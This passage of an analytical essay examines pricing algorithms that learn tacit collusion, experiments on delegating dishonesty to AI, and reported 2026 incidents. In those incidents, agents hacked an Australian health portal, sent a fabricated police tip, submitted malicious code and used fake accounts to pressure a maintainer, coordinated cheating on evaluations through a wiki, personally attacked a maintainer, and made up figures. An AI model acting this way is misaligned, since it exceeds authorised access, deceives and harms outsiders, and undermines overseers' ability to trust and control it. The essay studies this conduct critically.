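| | Station A earns | Station B earns | Drivers pay above cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both add 12 cents | €60 | €60 | €120 |
| A adds 7, B adds 12 | €70 | €0 | €70 |
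| A adds 12, B adds 7 | €0 | €70 | €70 |
| Both add 7 cents | €35 | €35 | €70 |

The stations face a prisoner's dilemma in which the high price is the cooperative choice. An experimenter who recorded only the players' earnings would count two high prices as successful cooperation, worth an extra €50 a day. That €50 comes entirely from the drivers, who are not players in the pricing game. If high prices also led some of them to drive less, drivers as a group would lose more than the stations gained.

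Economists call this collusion when sellers keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts, and tacit collusion when they do so without communicating.

### How a program learns to punish a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table of estimates, one for each price it could charge after each combination of prices in the previous period. An estimate covers the profit from charging that price now plus all later profit, with each period counting for 5% less than the one before. After each period, the program corrects the estimate for the price it has just charged:

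new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period)

At first the program picks prices at random to find out what they earn. Over time it does this less often and instead picks the price it estimates will earn the most.

To see how this can keep prices up, suppose the programs at both petrol stations have arrived at the same rule: add 12 cents if both charged the same price yesterday, and 7 cents if they charged different prices. As long as neither cuts its price, each station earns €60 a day, which is worth 60/(1 − 0.95) = €1,200 in total. Station A's program now tries a cut:

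1. On the first day, A earns €70 and B earns nothing.
2. On the second day, both add 7 cents, because their prices differed the day before, and each earns €35.
3. On the third day, both go back to 12 cents.

Cutting the price is worth 70 + 0.95 × 35 + 0.95² × 1,200 = €1,186, which is €14 less than leaving it alone. If both choices started at €1,200 in A's table, the estimate for cutting would now fall to 0.85 × 1,200 + 0.15 × (70 + 0.95 × 1,175) = €1,198, where €1,175 is the value of A's position on the second day. Holding the price now has the higher estimate, so A's program returns to 12 cents. Further trials would push the estimate for cutting towards €1,186.

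B's low price on the second day makes the cut unprofitable. It is also B's best choice that day, because B would sell nothing at 12 cents while A charges 7, so nobody has to program the punishment. However, the example starts with the rule already in place. Real programs would have to find it by trial and error while their rival was also experimenting, which takes a very long time.

Calvano and colleagues let 1,000 pairs of programs play until their behaviour settled. Each program chose among 15 prices for a product that cost 1 to make and would sell for about 1.47 under competition. The researchers measured the result as a share of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring:

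Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across a wide range of settings for the learning method, Δ was between 70% and 90%. At 80%, each of the two petrol stations would earn €55 a day instead of €35.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, and the program that had cut first lost 3 to 4% of its long-run profit. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish a price cut, and they earned little more than competitive profits. This is good evidence that punishment kept prices up, rather than a failure to learn that undercutting is profitable.

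Δ was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common between two sellers, rare among three and almost unknown among four, although some later experiments found more of it.

### People and programs punish differently

Calvano and colleagues did not directly compare their algorithms with people. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using twelve versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is a pricing game with only two prices. The versions differed in the reward for cooperating and the chance of another round. The researchers had Q-learning programs play each version and compared their play with that of people in earlier experiments and in new sessions with 240 participants.

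With the programs on standard settings, people cooperated more than the programs in all twelve versions of the game, and significantly more in eight. In one version, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the programs less than 1%. When the programs experimented much more, they cooperated more than people in only two versions, by 2 to 4 percentage points. In both, cooperation was very rewarding and the game was likely to continue. These results don't support the idea that software is generally better at collusion than people.

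People and the programs also punished defection differently. Where cooperation was common, people mostly played tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, or grim trigger, which stops cooperating for good after a defection. The programs often used win-stay, lose-shift, the rule from the petrol example, which returns to cooperation after one round of punishment. Many other programs learned to cooperate only after both players had defected, so a pair of them alternated between cooperation and defection. An investigator who looked only for the punishments people use could miss both of the programs' rules.

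These findings depend on whether the programs keep the same partners. When Kasberger and colleagues had programs change partners within groups of ten, cooperation fell below 10% in most versions, and grim trigger became the main way of sustaining it. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new rivals, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%, but the new pairs then learned to coordinate. Neighbouring petrol stations are more like the fixed pairs because they compete with each other for years.

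Normann and Sternberg (2023) also ran laboratory markets in which one seller used a program that played a version of tit-for-tat and the others were people. With three sellers, prices were higher than in all-human markets, but the seller with the program earned less than its rivals. With four sellers, prices did not differ significantly. Even one program among human sellers can therefore sometimes raise the prices buyers pay. Knowing for certain that a program was present did not significantly affect collusion, so there was no sign of the effect that labels have in other games. Werner (2022) found that self-taught programs could be more collusive than people.

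### What happened to German petrol margins

German petrol stations must report every price change to a federal transparency unit within a minute, and apps then show the prices to drivers. The rule helps drivers find cheap fuel, but it also lets stations watch one another's prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in a draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to follow 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018.

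Stations do not announce what software they use, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in pricing. They looked at how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. If at least two of these measures had their sharpest break within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. They identified 3,323 adopters, more than half of which adopted in the spring or summer of 2017, when pricing software was reportedly becoming widely available in Germany.

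The breaks are modest. On average, stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six a day to nine, and those with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the accepted version of the study replaced the size of price changes with responses to oil prices and local weather. That version classed about 20% of stations as adopters.

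Stations that adopted the pricing software were more often in dense areas with many competitors, and a simple comparison with other stations showed almost no effect on margins. The researchers then predicted each station's adoption from adoption at the brand's other stations. If many of those had adopted, the brand's headquarters had probably supported the software, and that decision should not depend on conditions at any one station. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%.

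The most informative results come from postcodes with exactly two stations. Average margins there did not change when only one station adopted algorithmic pricing, but when both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, compared with markets where neither had adopted it. Pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

Estimates of this effect have varied between versions. Assad and colleagues put it at 28% in 2020, Clark and Ershov gave almost 40% for markets of two or three stations, and the Marketing Science Institute gave 30% when it announced a talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024). The published version (2024) keeps the main finding that margins rise only if all the stations in such a market adopt. In the 2021 draft, both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes, so it is not surprising that the estimate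 varies.

Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, so for a pair that adopted in mid-2017, the data include only about six months of higher margins. Once both had adopted, a station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

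### Did the simulation predict this?

In both the simulation and the German data, prices rose without any known agreement, programs responded to price cuts, and the effect took time to appear. Assad and colleagues regard the delay as a sign that the software was learning to collude. However, the German results differ from those of the laboratory markets with people, where one program among three sellers was enough to raise prices.

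The delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated programs learned far too slowly. At one typical setting they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. A station that changes its price nine times a day, or about 3,300 times a year, would need around 260 years. Software that reconsidered the price every minute would need 19 months, but few stations sell enough fuel in a minute to show whether a price is working.

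Calvano and colleagues reply to this objection that their programs began raising prices long before they settled, and that companies can train software before using it. Training in advance helps less in pricing than in chess, because each pair of rivals may coordinate in its own way. But the rematched programs needed less than a tenth of the original learning time, and more advanced methods than Q-learning should be faster still.

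Nobody outside the industry knows whether the German software learned in this way. Suppliers advertise "machine learning" and reveal little else. The fullest public description covers software from a Danish company, a2i Systems, and does not mention experimenting with prices, which is central to Q-learning. A German trade magazine reported that this software was available in Germany in 2017, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there. Software that does not experiment could still keep prices up if it plans ahead and matches every cut quickly, since a rival would then gain very little by cutting first.

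The method for dealing with non-random adoption also assumes that a brand's decision to adopt the software affects a station's margin only through the station's own use of it, which is hard to check. A headquarters that buys pricing software may well rethink its pricing policy at the same time, and a new policy could both change margins and produce the breaks used to identify adopters. The researchers found no effect when they substituted a randomly chosen brand's adoption rate, but that test would not detect a policy change within the station's own brand. An alternative method based on local broadband quality avoids this problem and gave similar though somewhat larger estimates of the overall effect, but it could not be used for the two-station comparison.

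Software could also raise margins by predicting demand better, with no effect on competition. To test this, Assad and colleagues looked at stations with no competitor in their postcode and found no significant change in average margins. The estimates in the 2021 draft are too imprecise to settle the question. Margins rose by an estimated 0.3 cents at these stations (standard error 0.5) and 0.9 cents at the others (standard error 0.2), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The contrast between one adopter and two is stronger evidence that competition changed, because better predictions should help a station whether or not its neighbour has the software.

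Even if competition did weaken, learned punishment is only one possible explanation. Brown and MacKay show in a model that prices can rise without collusion when firms choose pricing algorithms instead of individual prices. Hansen, Misra and Pai show that programs can overprice because they make correlated mistakes while experimenting. Clark and Ershov add that two stations may have bought the same software, and the supplier could use data from both to coordinate their prices.

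UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes research by the economist David Byrne on seven years of prices in Melbourne, Australia. Large fuel retailers there coordinated through a private platform for sharing price data, and margins rose by about 30%. Since a shared service can have an effect this large, a similar rise in Germany does not prove that programs learned to collude by themselves.

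The German study is good though not conclusive evidence that drivers paid more where competing stations all used pricing software. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change, but possibly for the wrong reason, which matters for predicting prices in other markets. Rivals with different software should be less of a concern if a shared supplier caused the increase, but different software may not help if the programs learned to punish price cuts.

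Calvano and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which competition authorities obtain the programs and run them in a simulated copy of the market. They could then force one program to cut its price and see how the others respond, which no one can do with a human manager.

### Language models and the RealPage cases

A language model can set a sensible price without hundreds of thousands of trials. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 periods, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

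This weakens the objection that learning takes too long, but it does not show that every language model will collude. In an earlier version of their study, Kasberger and colleagues tested a GPT-3.5 model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its cooperation did not change with the reward for cooperating or the chance of another round, though both affected how people and Q-learning programs played. Both models are now old, and neither experiment had real customers.

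The best-known legal dispute over pricing software concerns RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023 that claimed the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. The US Department of Justice also sued, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would restrict how RealPage uses landlords' confidential data. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement would not establish whether tenants overpaid or by how much.

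The case also doesn't test what the simulations predicted, because it was about landlords feeding private information into one company's software. The simulated programs had access only to each other's past prices and had no common supplier. Competition law in most countries focuses on communication between rivals, so programs that learned on their own to keep prices high might never lead to a similar case, even if their customers paid much more.

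## Agents whose work harms people outside the task

When two petrol stations' pricing programs stop competing, drivers pay more, though they can see the price on the sign. In 2026, AI agents also caused trouble for an Australian health agency, an American police department and the maintainer of a software project, none of whom had chosen to deal with an AI. Experiments have shown that people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine, but those experiments are about people who want to cheat. They don't readily explain these three cases, in which nobody is reported to have asked for the harm.

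### Cheating by turning a dial

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task in which participants privately see a die roll and report the result. They earn one US cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six. Over ten rolls, an honest participant earns 35 cents on average, while one who always reports a 6 earns 60.

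In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those with a machine instructed it in one of three ways:

- They wrote rules stating which number to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- They chose one of three sets of examples to train it on, in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes too high, or always 6.
- They set a goal on a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

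In the second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate to the machine. About half did, regardless of the kind of instruction they had to give. The table's delegation figures for that study cover only the people who delegated.

| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants, both studies | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
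| A machine, given rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| A machine, given examples | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| A machine, given a goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Someone who turns a dial towards profit can get a machine to misreport a die roll without spelling out the lie, whereas someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has plainly told it to lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial makes cheating morally easier. They had not expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, because those people had to spell out any lie.

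The number of options may explain part of the difference between choosing examples and setting goals. Only one of the dial's seven settings asked for complete accuracy, so a participant who set it at random would look honest one time in seven, compared with one time in three for someone who picked examples at random. However, the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

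The die-roll task has predicted behaviour outside the laboratory better than most of the games have. Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which it predicted fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. But the task's ability to identify people who cheat does not establish that a dial would have as large an effect on someone delegating her company's accounts, who could lose far more by cheating than the 25 cents it earns in the game.

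### Models comply where people refuse

People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 principals wrote instructions for both a human agent and a language model. By their own account, the principals asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, while independent readers put the share at 40%. There was no evidence that principals asked the language model to cheat more than they asked the human agent to.

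The agents' behavior differed much more than the instructions did. Another 975 participants acted as agents and could earn money by following the instructions. When told to be honest, people and models nearly always complied. When told to cheat fully, many people still reported the true rolls, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

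Cheating in the die-roll task costs only the study's funder. For a fourth study, Köbis and colleagues used a tax game in which cheating clearly costs someone else money. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount to the Red Cross. The Red Cross, a third party, therefore lost 35 cents for every dollar they didn't report. Participants rated their support for the Red Cross at 5.7 out of 7.

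Principals intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%. The difference was statistically significant, but it cost the Red Cross only about 0.7 cents per dollar earned. Models complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, well below their rate in the die-roll task. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40% of requests for full cheating.

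Cheating can therefore increase even if principals behave no worse than before. Suppose 10 of 100 principals ask for full cheating. At these rates, human agents would carry out three or four of those requests. Models would carry out six in the tax game and nine or ten in the die-roll task.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A ban on misreporting in the specific task, placed right after the principal's instructions, worked best. General reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective. This is inconvenient for developers, because someone has to anticipate each dishonest act to forbid it. All four models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current agents would comply.

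### Delegation that makes people more cooperative

Other experiments have found that delegating improves people's behaviour, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. People bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed, much as de Melo's participants programmed cars to drive more cooperatively than they themselves drove.

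Delegation also helped in the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must raise a set sum or risk losing what its members have kept. Suppose six people have £40 each and need to raise £120, with a 90% chance of losing everything if they fail. Each keeps £20 for certain if everyone gives £20, but only £4 on average if nobody gives anything. But any one of them would do even better by giving nothing while the others made up the difference.

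Groups reached the target significantly more often when members chose a ready-made agent or programmed their own. Han and colleagues see delegation as a form of commitment, because a player who has fixed her strategy in advance can't abandon it in anger when somebody else gives too little. Even when players could revise their programs, a bad first round seemed to affect them less than it did groups without agents. But individual earnings were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves than use an agent, as did 74% of participants in Köbis's last two studies.

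These results are compatible with the cheating experiments. In the collective-risk dilemma, a principal whose agent gives too little may lose her own money along with everyone else's, whereas a principal who underdeclared income in the tax game lost nothing. Programming an agent is also closer to writing rules than to turning a dial, and among people who delegated, those who wrote rules cheated the least. Neither kind of experiment supports a general claim that delegation makes people behave better or worse. The collective-risk games also provide little evidence about harm to outsiders, since everyone who could lose money could influence the outcome.

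### Three events in 2026

On 19 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for public health insurance. OpenAI, the principal, was training and evaluating the model internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, and it says the model should have used published statistics. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model retrieved internal files and credentials and wrote files to the service, but did not access individual patients' records. OpenAI's models had also obtained information from other Australian agencies, some of it publicly available.

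Services Australia heard nothing about the breach for 12 weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not write to the agency until 10 September. It sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and agency staff first saw it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts".

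OpenAI's first notice, an email sent in September, said that the company had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its statement published on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency needs to know early whether credentials were retrieved so that it can decide which passwords to change.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. 24tv.ua's *ИИ-агент OpenAI за собственным решением взломал правительственные базы данных Австралии* reports that OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models with tools, replaced their direct web access with stored copies of pages, and plans to pay for cyber defences at the affected agencies from a $1 billion fund.

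In the second event, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 with example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. On 18 July, the model sent the city's police a tip from a supposed witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page. The page had not described any suspect.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, so it could not have told the police about it for at least ten weeks. The police had already marked the tip as spam and had not passed it to their Real-Time Crime Center. A tip that got through could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic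 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The principal in the third event was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July, it was testing how well models from Anthropic and OpenAI could attack a practice network. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reports that Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It had left internet access on and disabled the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol also used real accounts and services outside the practice network, which the institute had not approved and the task did not require, according to OpenAI.

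The institute noticed the OpenAI model's activity on 28 July, and news of the tests was public by 4 August. The maintainer had presumably seen the fake accounts' messages before anyone explained where they came from. The institute is adding controls on when agents can access the internet and live monitoring meant to block malicious agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that stops a model when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier would probably not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because that model was supposed to have web access and sent the tip through an ordinary form.

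### Harm that nobody requested

The die-roll experiments vary how easily a principal can get a machine to cheat for her. OpenAI gained nothing when a model broke into a health portal, and a published figure would have completed the task. The fall in honesty from 95% to 15% therefore does not explain the Medicare breach. The models' willingness to follow dishonest requests does not explain it either, because nobody is reported to have made such a request.

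A broad goal can still cause trouble in both settings, because it leaves the method to the machine. In the laboratory, principals used that freedom to get dishonest reports without explicitly asking for them. In the Medicare case, the model used a method that its principal says it did not want. Anthropic classifies most of the behaviour described in its own report as persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Detailed rules would limit this, but an agent that needs a rule for every step is not much use for research.

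The experiments with warnings are more relevant. Anthropic's instructions in the Philadelphia case barred the model from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. As in the die-roll task, a ban helped only if someone had anticipated the act. Even a specific instruction can fail. In another evaluation, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted the form several times because it wrongly expected another confirmation page.

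In Köbis's die-roll task, models nearly always reported honestly when their principals told them to, but this reassuring result does not seem to carry over to real deployments. In the die-roll task, the model has seen the roll and only needs to repeat it, whereas an agent looking for statistics can find that it has no honest way to get them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes another such case, in which a model asked for earnings figures used access keys without authorisation, still failed to find the figures, and made them up. A better laboratory test would sometimes make the assigned task impossible to complete honestly and record whether the agent says so.

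Nobody can calculate from these events how often agents harm outsiders. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and it warns that its incident reports do not show how common such behaviour is. Other cases may have gone unnoticed. All three events also happened during testing, with some safeguards missing in at least two of them, so the rate among customers' agents could be different. Nobody has compared how often people and agents cause such harm on the same tasks, though a researcher who was refused access to a spending figure would probably have emailed the agency or given up.

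### What an outsider can do

Players in the games can often punish bad treatment by rejecting an offer or ending cooperation, but only if they know that someone has wronged them and can reduce that player's payoff. Services Australia didn't know that the breach had happened or who was behind it. The agent gained access between about 4 and 5 a.m., so a message saying that it was an AI might have gone unread.

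The Philadelphia police did better with an ordinary spam filter, which kept the false tip away from detectives without anyone having to know that an AI had written it. Defences like this do not depend on the agent or its principal being honest, but they place the burden on the outsider, and a more convincing tip might have got through the filter.

In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board for tips on cheating in their evaluations, according to Fortune (2026). A moderator noticed in June and started deleting the posts, but the agents put up backup pages. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that on 21 June visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the site the way a person would, and that the editing stopped the next day. Someone at OpenAI seems to have ended it, although the timing alone does not prove that.

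Refusing an agent can also make things worse. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Alignment Science Blog that an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, after he rejected its code change. The agent was trying to get him to reverse the decision. A player who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game loses only money, but the maintainer's reputation was at risk, and he could not easily threaten the agent in return.

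Outsiders can threaten the company behind an agent if they can find out which company it is, and that usually depends on the company telling them. OpenAI knew about the wiki but chose not to disclose it, and it has acknowledged some incidents only after others made them public, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. In September, about a week before Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach, OpenAI published six incident reports and introduced a framework under which any employee can flag an incident for investigation and possible publication. The framework could speed up disclosure, but the company still decides what to publish. A legal deadline for notifying the people affected would give outsiders a firmer right to be told, provided that the company had noticed the harm.

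### Whom people blame

Officials mostly blamed the companies, and their sharpest criticism was about the delays. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, called the breach unacceptable and said that OpenAI had taken far too long to report it. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime. Philadelphia's police said that a two-month delay was unacceptable, and that the false tip was no less serious because their own safeguards had limited the damage.

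These statements come from organisations with reputations to protect, so they are weak evidence about how the public assigns blame. In contrast, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) found in *Shifting the Blame*, a laboratory study of games between people, that a player who left an unfair choice to someone else largely escaped punishment, because those who lost out punished whoever had made the choice.

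That may not happen when the delegate is an AI, because an AI has no earnings to take away. People could then direct their anger at the principal instead, unless they think she had no say in what the AI did. That belief may explain the leniency in Fu and colleagues' bargaining game.

The 2026 events cannot show how people would divide blame between a user and a developer, because OpenAI and Anthropic filled both roles in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases. The roles were separate in the institute's test, where the institute had chosen the task and left the internet connection on, and Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic nevertheless called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), and the institute changed its own controls, so both evidently thought they had something to fix. An ordinary car owner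 whose agent lied to a buyer would be less able to foresee the problem than either organization, and might reasonably expect the developer to take more of the blame.

### What an agent owes to outsiders

One view is that agents should give some weight to the interests of people affected by their work, even when neither the principal nor the law requires it. Outsiders, like the cyclist who will share the road with the used car, take no part in the negotiation. When people act for others, their scruples give outsiders some protection, as when human agents refused to cheat the Red Cross even though refusing cost them money. Outsiders lose that protection if companies replace those people with machines designed to serve only the principal.

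Anthropic takes a limited version of this view in its published constitution for Claude. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent the other side's interests.

The opposing view is that an agent should do what its principal wants within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. One argument for making the law the only limit is that legislatures are better placed than software companies to decide how much a seller owes a stranger. An agent that weighs everyone's interests is also harder to predict. It might quietly concede money to a buyer with a sad story, or report its owner to the authorities over something it had misunderstood.

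However, the law is an uncertain limit on what agents do. After the Medicare breach, Australian ministers were still asking whether their existing law was adequate. Legislators may also take years to address harms that agents can cause within hours.

The breach is wrong under both views, since nobody had authorised the access and no interest of OpenAI's could justify it. The views differ more on the used car. Suppose its brakes are worn but still pass inspection, the buyer does not ask about them, and local law does not require a private seller to mention them. An agent that only follows its owner's lawful wishes can stay silent. An agent that also considers the cyclist should probably mention the brakes, or at least advise the owner to mention them. Advising the owner is fairly consistent with both views, but it protects the cyclist only if the owner listens.

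Neither view helps unless agents act on the principles they can state. The UK AI Security Institute replayed its test and told Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may be less restrained when they believe the situation is real.

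## How to test whether a game result holds in a deployment

Few of the field studies of AI agents began as tests of a result from a game. The loan and debt experiments compared callers, for example, and Project Deal compared two models. Anyone who sets these studies beside the games has to guess which of the many differences between them mattered. Researchers who design a study for the comparison can replace much of the guesswork with measurement. They would take five steps:

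1. State the mechanism that they think produced the result in the game.
2. List what differs between the game and the deployment.
3. Measure those differences.
4. Predict the effect in the deployment and write the prediction down.
5. Run the test.

Not every game result needs to be tested this way. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that critics often fault laboratory studies for failing to generalise when nobody meant them to. An experimenter may want to check whether a theory's prediction holds in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen at all. Calvano and colleagues' pricing simulation showed that simple programs can learn to punish price cuts without being told to. That finding holds whether or not any petrol station uses such a program. Mook also thought that artificial conditions can strengthen a conclusion. If a program that only keeps a table of estimates can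 learn to punish price cuts, it would be odd to assume that more capable software cannot. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983), in *Beyond External Validity*, likewise argued that external validity matters less when the aim is to test a theory.

This defence is fair for many games, but not when someone uses a game's result as a forecast. Karpus and colleagues' trust game is good evidence that people can exploit a machine without mistrusting it. But they also warned about self-driving cars, and that prediction needed evidence from traffic.

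### Stating the mechanism and listing the differences

Suppose a second-hand marketplace lets sellers use AI agents and is considering having the agents ask each buyer for a small tip for the seller after a sale. The sharing game that von Schenk and colleagues ran is a natural guide, because tipping also means giving money away with little to gain. People in the game shared less with a machine than with a person, perhaps because they thought nobody would receive the machine's money, or because the machine made the person behind it feel remote.

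These mechanisms lead to different predictions. If beliefs about the money are the cause, a line saying that the seller gets the tip should raise tipping a lot. If remoteness is the cause, the line should raise tipping less, and a photograph of the seller might raise it more.

Researchers should also name the setting before they see any results, because with so many possible settings it is easy to find one afterwards that fits. Only 34 of the 52 papers in Navarro-Martinez and Pirla's review mentioned a field setting that their games should relate to. In other papers, researchers have linked such games to activities as varied as fishing for shrimp and registering library books.

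For the tip request, the list of differences might look like this:

| | Sharing game | Tip request | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Americans recruited online | People who have just bought something | Account records and a short survey |
| Who gets the money | Stated in most versions | Left to the buyer to guess | A question at the moment of choice |
| Stakes | One of 30 choices counted; average earnings of £2.23 for about nine minutes | A pound or two of the buyer's own money | Payment records |
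| Way out | Players had to pick one of two options | Buyers can close the app | Count of buyers who see the request and leave |
| Earlier dealings | At most a single move by the machine | The buyer has just haggled with the agent | Chat logs |

Some differences between a game and a deployment matter more than they seem to. In the Barcelona study of charitable gifts, the game predicted real donations much better when players had to give away money they had earned. The information people can see may matter too. Mutzner and colleagues found no detectable effect of an AI label in groups whose members saw only the total contribution. If the marketplace pooled all of a day's tips, it would resemble their game more than von Schenk's.

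### The transport formula

When the difference lies in the mix of people, researchers have a standard way to adjust for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the trial measured the effect in each age group, the researcher can weight those effects by New York's ages:

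P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles, P\* for probabilities in New York, and *z* for an age group. The left side is the probability of outcome *y* in New York if everyone there received treatment *x*. The effect in the new setting is the average of the old effects in each group, weighted by that group's share of the new population.

The formula assumes that the effect within each group is the same in both places. This may be reasonable for age, but Pearl and Bareinboim show that it can easily fail for other variables. Suppose the trial recorded language skills instead of age, and skills predict the effect only because they reflect age. If both cities have the same age distribution but New Yorkers acquire the skills earlier, the Los Angeles result needs no adjustment, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error. If New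 Yorkers are older, the result needs some adjustment. The data on skills look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to know why the cities' skills differ.

For the tip request, the groups could be buyers who believe that a person gets the money and buyers who believe that nobody does. In von Schenk and colleagues' game, people shared in 24.31% of choices when they knew that another participant would receive the machine's money, and in 9.36% when they knew that nobody would. Suppose a survey finds that 40% of the marketplace's users believe a person benefits and 60% believe nobody does. (This split is invented.) The predicted rate of tipping is then:

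0.40 × 24.31% + 0.60 × 9.36% = 9.72% + 5.62% = 15.3%

By the same formula, a line that convinced every buyer that a person gets the tip would raise the rate to 24.3%.

The players who received no information about the machine's money provide a rough check on the formula. Of these, 41.9% said afterwards that nobody got the money. If the rest had shared as often as players who knew that a person would be paid, the group's overall rate would have been 18.0%. If the rest had shared as often as players who knew that the machine kept its earnings, it would have been 11.7%. The actual rate was 14.5%, between the two, which fits the formula but also fits many other explanations.

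### When people choose a convenient belief

Buyers may form their belief about who gets the money during the exchange, rather than bring it with them as the example assumes. Only 18.2% of people who read the game's instructions without playing thought that nobody got the money, less than half the share among players. If players adopted the belief because it suited them, a survey of users with nothing at stake will understate how many hold it when an agent asks them for a tip.

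If the request shifts beliefs by about 24 percentage points, as much as playing the game seems to have done, only 16% of buyers would believe that a person benefits, and 84% would believe that nobody does. The predicted rate would then fall from 15.3% to 11.8%.

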